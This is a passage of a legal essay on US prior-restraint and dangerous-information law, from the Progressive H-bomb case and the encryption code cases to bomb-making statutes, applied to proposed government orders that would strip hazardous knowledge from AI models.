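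The government learned of the article from the magazine. Managing editor Samuel Day delivered a copy to the Department of Energy on February 27 and asked it to verify the technical accuracy, according to the findings of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Officials decided that a significant part was Restricted Data. They told the editors they did not want to stop the whole article and offered to help rewrite the secret portions. vLex's *The H Bomb Case* recounts that the editor, Erwin Knoll, replied that he was "incredulous that a writer with Morland's limited background" could so easily have found the country's most important secret. The magazine refused the offer and said it would publish unless a court stopped it.

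The government sued on March 8. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order the next day and heard the case on March 26, after both sides had filed sworn statements from scientists. Before ruling, he proposed submitting the disputed passages to five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chairman. The proposal failed. Papers Past's *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a newspaper report from that week, calls it a last-minute plea for voluntary censorship. Warren then banned the magazine from publishing the Restricted Data in the article until the case ended.

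### Judge Warren's reasons

Warren began by conceding that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and a group of skilled scientists. But he worried that it might help a medium-sized country "move faster" by sparing it mistakes. He noted that only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test. AI developers would now call the extra help that the article would give a capable group "uplift".

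The dispute over public sources was harder. The government conceded that some of the information was already public, but argued that public information can still become dangerous when someone selects, combines and explains it. Its witness Hans Bethe, a physicist, said that the article described concepts that did not appear in the public literature. Warren accepted this and found that no published work correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognize which facts mattered. As an example of what skill can do, he cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a magazine photograph.

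Warren then distinguished the Pentagon Papers case. He wrote that those documents were historical and that the government had shown little more than a risk of embarrassment. That summary was unfair, since several justices in the majority had expected real harm. He had better grounds for the distinction he called most vital, that Congress had passed a statute covering this information. He held that the statute was neither vague nor too broad, and that publishing information in a magazine counted as communicating or disclosing it.

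Warren's decision rested mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly banned the article, he would infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the mistake. Wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which no one could reverse. He therefore treated the technical passages as the modern equivalent of troop movements in wartime, although the country was at peace. He also saw no reason why the public needed those passages to debate nuclear policy.

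### The letter that ended the case

The magazine appealed, but no higher court ruled on the merits. While the ban was in force, the *Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed a letter with similar information, and the government dropped its suit. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979), and the magazine printed Morland's article that November (Parker, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, 2009).

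The government had kept one magazine from publishing the article for more than six months. Independent experts argued that the article contained no secret of the bomb, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*. If they were right, the ban protected very little, and even if Bethe was right, the information still reached the public because the order bound only the defendants and the people working for them.

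### What the ruling is worth as precedent

Parker writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classified information, but its formal authority is slight. Mark and Scher say that it does not bind courts outside its jurisdiction. A trial judge's ruling does not bind even other judges in the same district. Warren was deciding only whether to block publication of the article until a trial. He relied on written statements and declined to appoint a panel of experts, saying it would only add to the conflicting opinions. He remarked that wise and patriotic people held opposite views on the facts.

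Warren said that the government had met Stewart's test, and he stated in his formal findings that publication "will result" in irreparable damage. But in the opinion he wrote that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster. Before any explosion, a foreign government would have to decide to build the weapon, and then find the money, the materials and the scientists. The danger is much less direct than that of a submarine waiting for a troopship. It is hard to see how such a harm could be "immediate" unless the word includes any step towards a disaster that might follow years later.

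The opinion relies heavily on the disparity of risk, which is both its most attractive argument and its most troubling. It is sensible to worry more about errors that nobody can undo. But if the feared harm is large enough, the argument justifies a ban even when the harm is very unlikely, and a government can nearly always describe a catastrophe. Stewart's word "surely" and Brennan's rejection of conjecture guard against this. In a case about an engineered pandemic, a court that followed Warren would probably uphold many restraints, while one that followed Stewart would ask how likely the particular disclosure was to cause a pandemic.

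The statute is a firmer basis for the result, but it also raises doubts. The Act makes it a crime to communicate, transmit or disclose the protected information. In the Pentagon Papers case, the trial judge had found that similar words in the Espionage Act did not cover newspapers. Justice William O. Douglas agreed, because Congress had used the word "publish" in neighbouring sections when it meant publishing. Warren rejected this argument in one sentence. The injunction clause also may not be the "appropriately limited" authorization that White had in mind, since it covers any violation of a long Act on atomic energy. A new law could avoid both objections by stating plainly what it forbids and what a court may order.

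Warren also concluded that he would have issued the ban even without a statute. An official who sent Order C under unspecified "national security authorities" could cite that conclusion. But Warren had a statute, so the conclusion was unnecessary to his decision, and it contradicts Marshall's view that courts may not ban what Congress has chosen not to prohibit. It also relies on Stewart's test, so it is no stronger than Warren's finding that the damage was certain and immediate.

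The Act defines Restricted Data by subject, and an official had to read the article to know whether the Act applied. Nobody in the case disputed that a magazine article was speech. Today a court would therefore call the rule content-based and apply strict scrutiny as well as the rule against prior restraints. Warren did not explicitly ask whether the ban was the least restrictive means, but he noted that the government wanted only certain technical passages removed. An order to remove specific, narrowly defined knowledge from a model would likewise be easier to defend than a broader one.

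The government's argument that harmless public facts can be dangerous when combined is more useful to it now than it was in 1979. Morland gathered scattered facts, discarded the irrelevant ones and inferred what was missing, as a language model does with its training data. If the argument holds, officials may have reason to regulate a model while its sources stay public. However, Warren's reasoning depended partly on how rare Morland's skill was, and suppressing one synthesis accomplishes less when anyone can download a model with the same skill.

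This part of the case is the most discouraging for the government. Marshall had written in 1971 that a court of equity "will not do a useless thing", and White had doubted that an injunction could prevent much harm once other people had the documents. The *Press Connection* letter bore them out. Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same problem, since anyone could download a rival's model instead. A judge may still think a delay of some months is worthwhile. Warren did, observing that at some moments in history "time itself may be very important". But the government would have to show how long the delay was likely to last.

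### Born secrets, for and against

Defenders of the born secret doctrine argue that Congress restricted one category of knowledge, which concerns the most destructive weapon in existence, rather than giving officials a general power to censor science. Congress provided a way to release information from that category. Mark and Scher write that the Department of Energy keeps a running list of what it has declassified, and that the 1954 revision relaxed the standard to let officials release data that pose no "undue risk". Defenders also argue that waiting for an official to classify each new discovery would defeat the doctrine's purpose if the discoverer could publish first.

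Mark and Scher also point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that nine states are known to have them, and that there are no widely publicized reports of a non-state group obtaining one. They propose the Act as a model for classifying dangerous AI research. They say the contribution of secrecy "may be indirect", and indeed the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium could explain much of this record by itself. Their proposal would need a new statute, and they expect that courts would demand hard evidence of danger before enforcing it against a publisher.

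Morland has remained the doctrine's best-known critic. In a 2005 article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, which Mark and Scher quote, he objected that it covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture. It therefore includes questions of strategy and targeting on which citizens might want to vote, and places the one policy that has ever put the nation's survival at risk outside the First Amendment. Knoll made a related argument to Warren, saying that the country's security lay in open and informed debate and that an ineffective system of secrecy gave people a false sense of safety. Warren replied that citizens can debate the bomb without the technical details. That is a good answer for most readers, but a weaker one to the claim that the secrecy does not work, because the technical details are the evidence for that claim.

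Critics can also object that the rule gives no fair warning. Unlike a government employee handling marked documents, a private writer who reads only public sources has no markings to show what is secret. In the *Progressive* case, the government maintained that earlier publication, or even earlier declassification, did not settle whether information could be published. The writer can ask the Department of Energy, as Day did, but then the department may sue. Warren thought the statute clear enough as applied to an article about the inner workings of a hydrogen bomb. He did not have to consider a physics student or historian who comes close to restricted information without knowing what is restricted.

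The constitutional question remains open partly because the government seldom brings it to court. A prosecutor who charges someone with disclosing atomic secrets may have to reveal more of them at trial. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing Israel documents, some of which contained Restricted Data. Prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than with violating the Atomic Energy Act. Private writers who publish their own deductions are the most likely to win a challenge to the doctrine, and the government has not sought another injunction like the one Warren issued.

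Even a court that accepted the born secret doctrine for nuclear weapons might hesitate to extend it to biology. The first Act came at the end of a secret wartime project, when the government already controlled most of what it wanted to keep secret. Virologists have published freely for generations, so a born secret rule for pathogens would have to withdraw knowledge already in thousands of libraries. The case for trying is that making a pathogen takes far less equipment than making a hydrogen bomb, so missing information may be a larger part of what holds an attacker back. In its 1979 brief to Warren, the Federation of American Scientists named recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genes, as a technology that might one day produce "means of destruction that ought not be published" while raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. The Federation advised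 the two sides to settle out of court.

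## Encryption research and source code

The born secret rule covers only nuclear matters, but Congress has also let officials order inventors in any field to keep their work secret. The government used this power against cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret, in the late 1970s, and in the 1990s it tried to slow the spread of cryptography by requiring export licences. The lawsuits over those licences produced the leading American rulings on whether computer code is speech.

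### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can stop the patent office from publishing a patent application, which it would normally do. The Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency decides that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, according to a patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025). While the order is in force, the office does not publish the application or grant a patent. The inventor may not reveal the invention either, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *invention secrecy 2016* (2016).

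A secrecy order lasts a year, but officials renew most of them repeatedly, so the total slowly rises. Patent office data in the Federation of American Scientists' *invention secrecy 2017* (2017) show 5,784 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2017. Officials imposed 132 orders that year and rescinded 28. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a newer total of 6,543. Most orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop. Others, which officials call "John Doe" orders, apply to private inventors whose work the government has no property interest in. The patent office imposed 39 of those in fiscal 2017 and, according to the video, 18 in fiscal 2025.

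A John Doe order looks like a clear prior restraint, because it stops a private person from sharing what he has worked out, based on an official's opinion and without a judge's approval. Defenders of the Act can answer that the inventor asked the government for a monopoly and may claim compensation for the loss. The Act is also a limited template for removal orders because it applies only to people who seek patents. An inventor who publishes an idea without applying for a patent never receives a secrecy order, and a developer has no reason to file an application describing all the knowledge in its model.

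### Academic cryptography in the late 1970s

Until the 1970s, most American experts in cryptography worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. University researchers then began publishing strong methods. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main professional society for electrical engineers that members who discussed cryptography at international meetings might violate the arms export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford still took part in a conference that autumn, but he presented his graduate students' papers himself because the university's lawyers thought the students would be harder to defend.

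In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and on a group of Seattle inventors with a voice scrambler. Both complained publicly, and the government lifted the orders within months.

In May 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the arms export rules were unconstitutional to the extent that they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The same year, in *United States v. Edler Industries*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, read the rules on exporting "technical data" narrowly to avoid a constitutional violation.

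The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group that included academics and the agency's lawyer recommended that researchers send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the author could refuse. Like the physicists' committee of 1940, the scheme was voluntary. Davida, a member of the group, dissented from the recommendation.

### A book and a disk

Export law gave the government stronger control over encryption. The arms export rules listed encryption software alongside tanks and body armour, so anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence. This caused trouble because source code is a text for people but is also one step away from running on a computer. Programmers write it in a language such as C, which other people who know the language can read. A program called a compiler then turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor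 carries out directly. The Sixth Circuit noted in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that a computer cannot run source code until this conversion has taken place.

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption methods. The department said the book was outside its control. A week later, Karn asked about a disk containing the same code. The department classed the disk as a "defense article", which needed a licence, and rejected two appeals.

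Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington held that the arms export statute barred him from reviewing the classification, so only the constitutional claims remained. He assumed that the First Amendment covered the code. The government restricted it because the spread of encryption would make foreign communications harder to intercept, a reason unrelated to the ideas in the code. Richey therefore called the rule content-neutral and applied the intermediate scrutiny test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card.

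Karn's best argument was that the restriction did not fit its purpose. The algorithms were already available abroad, in the book and on the internet, and he said the NSA could break some of them anyway. Richey refused to examine this argument, saying that Karn was disguising a disagreement with the president's foreign policy as a factual dispute. Richey also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently because typing in or scanning the printed code takes more effort than using the disk.

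A government defending a removal order could use every step of this reasoning, arguing that it objects to what a model enables people to do and not to any idea, and that judges should not ask whether the same knowledge is available elsewhere. But intermediate scrutiny normally requires more proof than Richey demanded. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court had said that the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will directly and materially relieve them. *Reed*, the church-sign case, has also undermined Richey's starting point that the government's reason decides whether a rule is content-neutral.

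The appeals court never ruled on these points in Karn's case. While his appeal was pending, President Clinton moved licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, and the court sent the case back in 1997, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later recounted.

### Bernstein's licence

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. U.S. export rules restricted encryption but not hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, because Snuffle could turn a publicly available hash function into a means of encryption. His source code filled fewer than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

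When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, it told him he needed a licence for the source code, for a set of instructions in English and for his academic paper. It dropped its objection to the paper only after he sued.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for others to test it. A statement to the court from Harold Abelson, an MIT professor, made the point with square roots. A definition tells a reader what a square root is but not how to find one. Heron of Alexandria's method finds one by making a guess, averaging it with the number divided by the guess, and repeating until the answer is good enough. Source code is an exact notation for this kind of "how to" knowledge, which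 also worries officials when the subject is a weapon.

The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a computer without telling the user anything. Fletcher answered that source code cannot do so until someone compiles it, and that expression does not lose its protection because it also has some function. Otherwise, she wrote, the government could require licenses for speech as soon as computers responded to spoken commands, as they now do.

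The licence scheme failed because its procedure lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide the application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and courts could not review a refusal. Order B, the licence for AI models, has similar gaps, though its standard is more definite.

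The government also compared its rules to building permits, which nobody considers censorship even when a newspaper needs one for a printing plant. Fletcher rejected the comparison because the rules regularly subjected scientific expression to an official's review, and there was evidence that some people in the field had begun to censor themselves. A developer would make the same argument against a test that every new model must pass.

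Judge T. G. Nelson dissented. He thought that source code was a tool for building an encryption machine, and that nearly everyone who obtained it wanted the machine and had no interest in reading the code. In his view, Bernstein could argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but could not have the whole scheme struck down. His argument is serious because the majority voided a licensing system that mostly affected people who were not trying to teach.

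Fletcher described her ruling as narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive or decide whether the rules were content-based. But she added that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as distinct from encryption products, would appear to "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". A developer challenging a removal order would rely on that line, because such an order is by definition aimed at knowledge.

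Anyone quoting the Ninth Circuit's 1999 opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* would have to present it as argument and not as law, because the court withdrew it that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The law professor Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his work, and that other courts have cited the opinion widely even though it has no legal force.

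### Junger and the padlock

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export the first chapter of his textbook in print but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained the restricted code. The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that the code's function overshadowed its expression.

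The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it as an "expressive means" of sharing information and ideas about their craft. A court considers the code's function later, when it weighs the government's interest under intermediate scrutiny. Martin accepted that national security can outweigh protected speech, but he repeated the *Turner* requirement that the harms be real and found that the record did not settle whether it did so here. He sent the case back because the Commerce Department had just amended its rules.

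*Junger* is binding precedent in four midwestern and southern states that source code is speech, but it gives very little guidance on how much regulation that speech can withstand. The export litigation as a whole also gives very little, because in all three cases the government changed its rules or settled before an appeals court could make a final decision on whether licensing encryption code was constitutional.

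Orin Kerr, another law professor, soon objected that Martin's reasoning would make everything speech, because every object or act conveys information about itself. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, Kerr imagines someone who has designed a new padlock and wants to explain it. The best way is to hand over a padlock and let the other person take it apart, so by Martin's reasoning the padlock would be speech. Kerr wrote that robbing a bank is likewise the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one.

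Kerr is right about Martin's sentence, but the result in *Junger* can stand without it. Unlike a padlock, source code is a notation that programmers write for one another to read, as the cryptographers in *Bernstein* said in sworn statements. Kerr's objection is much stronger for object code, which people mostly run and seldom read. It has little force for Order A, the rule on training data, because the documents on that list are ordinary prose, but a model's weights are a harder case.

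### An injunction that survived

Film studios scrambled their DVDs to prevent copying. DeCSS, a program that unscrambled them, appeared on the internet in 1999. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, wrote an online article about DeCSS and included its source code and object code at the end. He testified that his readers expected to see the evidence. The studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans trafficking in tools for bypassing such protections. The trial judge ordered him to stop posting the program and to stop knowingly linking to sites that offered it.

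In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld the injunction. The court accepted that computer code can be speech, and said that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. But it held that the Act was content-neutral as applied to DeCSS, because it regulated the program's ability to decrypt DVDs and not any information the code conveyed to a reader. The court compared the program to a skeleton key and held that the ban passed intermediate scrutiny.

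*Corley* is more useful to the government than any of the export cases, because it is a final ruling that upheld a ban on posting code. Hundreds of websites offered the code, DeCSS, by the end of 1999. The trial judge acknowledged that it was still widely available but granted the injunction anyway, hoping the ruling would put others on notice. In the *Progressive* case, however, the government dropped its case as soon as a newspaper had printed similar information. A developer that received Order C could not count on a judge to find the order pointless just because a rival's model held the same knowledge.

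*Corley* probably does not extend to instructions for making a pathogen, though. A user could run DeCSS with a click, without understanding how it worked. Laboratory instructions have an effect only if a person reads, understands and follows them, so a rule against them targets the information they convey. The ruling fits better when the model does the harm itself, for example by writing and running a cyberattack for someone who could not follow the code. In 2026, another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled on functional code in a case about files for printing guns.

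The Copyright Act's exception for encryption research did not spare researchers from threats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, Edward Felten, a university professor who had defeated a protection system for digital music, was warned that presenting his findings in public could make him liable. An exception for vaccine laboratories in a removal law might be just as unreliable if they had to prove in court that they qualified.

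### Public information under the arms export rules

The arms export rules still require a licence for "technical data", meaning information needed to design, make or repair a listed weapon. Sending such data to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Information in the public domain is exempt, but the State Department has cast doubt on how far the exemption goes. In 2013 it said that people can seldom combine public data for use on a weapon without using proprietary information or "creating a data set that itself is not in the public domain". In 2015 it proposed that information published without official authorization should not count as public, but it never adopted the proposal.

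These statements made Christopher Stagg, an export lawyer, fear prosecution if he taught with examples drawn from bookstores, libraries and the internet, so he sued. In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), the Second Circuit held that the rules as written did not cover his plans, including combining and modifying public material, which made his constitutional challenge moot.

The 2013 statement restates the government's argument from the *Progressive* case in a new form. The argument is relevant to AI models because their training data combines an enormous amount of public material. Developers can take some comfort from the ruling because the court applied the exemption as written. However, the court did not decide whether officials may require a licence for technical information that a private person has worked out but not yet published. On paper, officials have very wide discretion,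 since they may refuse a licence whenever they consider refusal "advisable", and the rules exclude the ordinary form of judicial review.

### The 2026 request

In the 1990s the government wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading, but in 2026 it became worried that AI models would break the encryption everyone relies on. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

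The New York Times gave a similar account on December 3. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA also asked the two companies to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA disputed these reports on December 8 (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

Even if the reports are accurate, the government only made a request, which the companies were legally free to refuse. No judge has had to consider whether it could have ordered them to comply.

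In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the two companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which should withstand quantum computers. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. In the statement, they announced no pause, but they have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

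Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing such research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so attacking it is part of making it safe. She also argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Karn made the same point about availability abroad, and its strength depends on how close other laboratories are to those discoveries. A delay has a clearer purpose here than it had for the hydrogen bomb article, because defenders can use the time to move their systems to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving theirs in the first half of 2027.

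A company that regretted agreeing might argue that the request was coercive. *Bantam Books*, the case of the Rhode Island commission, lets a court consider the practical effect of a government request, whatever the government calls it. VandeHei wrote that the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime", and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. But both companies have publicly endorsed the government's approach, and a company that wants to cooperate has no reason to sue.

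The companies also said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards would restrict what the models do for users and need not remove any knowledge. Removal would be very hard here. The weaknesses the researchers found were not public, so Order A's list could not have included a document describing them, and the ability used to find them is largely skill in mathematics.

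## Instructions for committing crimes

Secrecy orders and export licences apply before anyone has misused the information. American law also allows prosecutors, and sometimes victims, to act after a person has shared dangerous know-how, but only in narrow circumstances. For example, a person can go to prison for teaching a would-be bomber how to build a bomb, but a library commits no crime by lending out the same instructions.

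### Incitement, and why manuals rarely qualify

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had spoken at a rally where hooded figures, some of them armed, burned a cross. He said there might have to be "some revengeance taken" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, and the Court reversed the conviction.

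A technical manual seldom meets any part of this test. It explains how to do something and usually does not urge anyone to do it now. A reader may act months later or never, and the publisher rarely knows who the reader is. In its 1997 *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information*, the Justice Department doubted that the general publication of written material advocating crime could ever meet the test (excerpted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013).

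The department also argued that the test is wrong for instructions. Courts apply it strictly because advocacy is often close to political speech and the danger is often remote. Both reasons are weak when someone deliberately helps a particular criminal. The department gave the example of a person who teaches a friend in October how to cheat on a tax return due the following April. The teacher is guilty of aiding tax fraud even though the fraud is six months away.

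### Speech that is part of a crime

Courts have long allowed governments to punish speech that is an integral part of a crime. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court let Missouri stop a union from picketing an ice company to force it into an illegal restraint of trade. For the same reason, the First Amendment does not protect the words a person uses to hire a killer or agree to a fraud.

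Aiding and abetting, which means helping someone commit a crime with the aim that it succeed, can also consist entirely of speech. In *United States v. Barnett* (1982), the Ninth Circuit held that a publisher of instructions for making illegal drugs did not have an automatic First Amendment defence to that charge. This principle is hardest to apply to a book sold to the general public, because the publisher and the criminal never meet.

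### The murder manual

In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse. Trevor's father, Lawrence Horn, had hired Perry to collect $2 million from Trevor's settlement for paralysing injuries, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Perry had prepared with *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin. In the trial court in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, both sides accepted that Paladin had sold about 13,000 copies since 1983.

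The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin conceded that it had intended the book as a training manual for murderers, an admission that Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) call surprising in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. It argued that the First Amendment protected the book anyway. The trial judge agreed, but the Fourth Circuit reversed in 1997 and allowed the suit to proceed.

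Judge Michael Luttig wrote that the book's instructions were so detailed that it was as if the instructor were present at the crime. He thought a jury could find that they had no real use except to train murderers. He reasoned that if the First Amendment protected such a book, it would also protect someone who published plans for poisoning a city's water and openly admitted wanting readers to carry them out.

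Luttig also said that the First Amendment might bar liability for someone who merely foresees, or even knows, that others could misuse the information. Media organizations had warned that every crime copied from a film would lead to a lawsuit. He answered that broadcasters almost never intend viewers to copy the crime, and that a jury could not infer such intent from an ordinary film. Other courts had already rejected such suits. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), the Fifth Circuit refused to hold a magazine liable after a boy died copying a dangerous practice it had described.

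The Supreme Court declined to review the *Rice* ruling, and Paladin settled in 1999 before a jury could decide the case. The ruling is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Paladin conceded intent, which any publisher with a careful lawyer would deny. An AI developer would be in a much better position than Paladin because it sells a general-purpose product, and its refusal safeguards, even when they fail, are evidence that it does not want to help murderers.

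### The federal ban on teaching bomb-making

Hours after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted directions on the internet for building the same type of bomb. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute such information for criminal purposes. The Senate approved her proposal unanimously, but House and Senate negotiators removed it and asked the Justice Department for a study instead.

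The U.S. Department of Justice (1997) found at least 50 publications in the Library of Congress that dealt largely with making bombs and similar weapons, and one website that listed more than 110 texts. Farmers, engineers and soldiers had lawful uses for some of this material. A bombing suspect in Kansas told investigators he had used an article in *Reader's Digest* about the murder of a judge. Members of a Minnesota tax-protest group learned to make the poison ricin from a mail-order pamphlet. The department concluded that a ban on indiscriminately distributing such information would face serious First Amendment problems, but that a law limited by the distributor's intent or knowledge would be constitutional in most or all cases.

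Feinstein's first version applied to anyone who "intends or knows" that the information "will likely be used" for a crime. A publisher who expected some unknown reader to misuse a chemistry text might have broken it. The department proposed limiting the knowledge requirement to what the distributor knows about a particular recipient, and the law that Congress passed in 1999 has that limit. It is section 842(p) of title 18 of the U.S. Code. As the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) summarizes it, prosecutors must prove three things:

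- The defendant taught or demonstrated how to make or use a weapon, or distributed information about doing so. Distribution probably includes email and websites, since the internet was Congress's main concern.
- The weapon was an explosive, a destructive device such as a grenade, or a weapon of mass destruction. The last term includes weapons that spread disease, toxic chemicals or dangerous radiation. It does not include cyberattacks.
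- The defendant either intended someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or knew that the person receiving it intended to do so.

Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone carried out an attack. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

The third element can be met by knowledge or by intent. The knowledge rule covers an instructor who does not care what his pupil does but knows that the pupil is planning an attack. The intent rule also covers a person who publishes instructions in the hope that a stranger will use them. The Justice Department called that the more difficult case. It believed the government could punish such a publisher, but admitted that proving the publisher's purpose might be very hard when the publisher and the reader had not worked together.

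A virologist who publishes a paper on how a pathogen spreads might satisfy the first two elements but would still commit no crime. The same is true of a developer whose model answers a question about that paper, unless the developer means to help an attacker or knows that the user is one.

### Advice to terrorist groups

Congress has made it a crime to knowingly provide "material support" to a foreign organization that the State Department has listed as terrorist. Material support includes money, weapons, training and "expert advice or assistance". In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), two citizens and six organizations wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a listed group, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. They argued that the crime should require an intent to further terrorism.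 The Court rejected this because Congress had required only that people know about the group's terrorist status or activities.

The government argued that the lenient *O'Brien* test from the draft-card case should apply because the statute regulated conduct. The Court rejected this argument too, because whether the plaintiffs could lawfully teach the group depended on the content of the lesson. That required more demanding review, which the Court has since described as strict scrutiny.

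The Court still upheld the ban by six votes to three. The majority accepted that even peaceful training could help a violent group, for example by bringing in relief money that the group could divert to attacks. It deferred to the factual judgments of Congress and the executive, explaining that in national security matters the government must often act on informed judgment without concrete evidence.

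*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* is probably the government's best authority for a removal order. It shows that a content-based ban on technical advice can survive demanding review, and that judges may accept official predictions about an indirect harm. A court taking the same approach to an AI model might not require proof that the model had helped anyone build a weapon. But the majority put great weight on how little speech the statute reached. The statute covered only speech directed to, coordinated with, or controlled by the listed groups. The plaintiffs remained free to publish their lessons in a book that any member of the Kurdistan Workers' Party could buy. A removal order would keep the knowledge from everyone who used the model, including people the government had no reason to suspect.

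In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the federal crime of "encouraging or inducing" illegal immigration by reading it to require intent. Helaman Hansen had taken almost $2 million from immigrants by falsely promising them citizenship through adult adoption. He argued that the law was unconstitutional because it could apply to someone who simply told a relative to stay in the country. The Court ruled against him by seven votes to two, holding that the law covers only people who purposefully solicit or help with specific acts that they know to be illegal. Without that limit, the law might have punished a great deal of ordinary speech. A court could try to narrow a broad law on dangerous knowledge in the same way, but an order to change a model doesn't involve a wrongdoer whose intent the government could be required to prove.

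### When advice counts as speech

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* on March 31, 2026, makes it harder for a government to avoid these rules by classifying advice as conduct. Colorado barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor there, used only conversation in her work, but the lower courts classed her talk therapy as professional conduct and required only a rational reason for the ban. Eight justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that her speech did not become conduct just because the state called it a treatment, and the Court sent the case back for stricter review.

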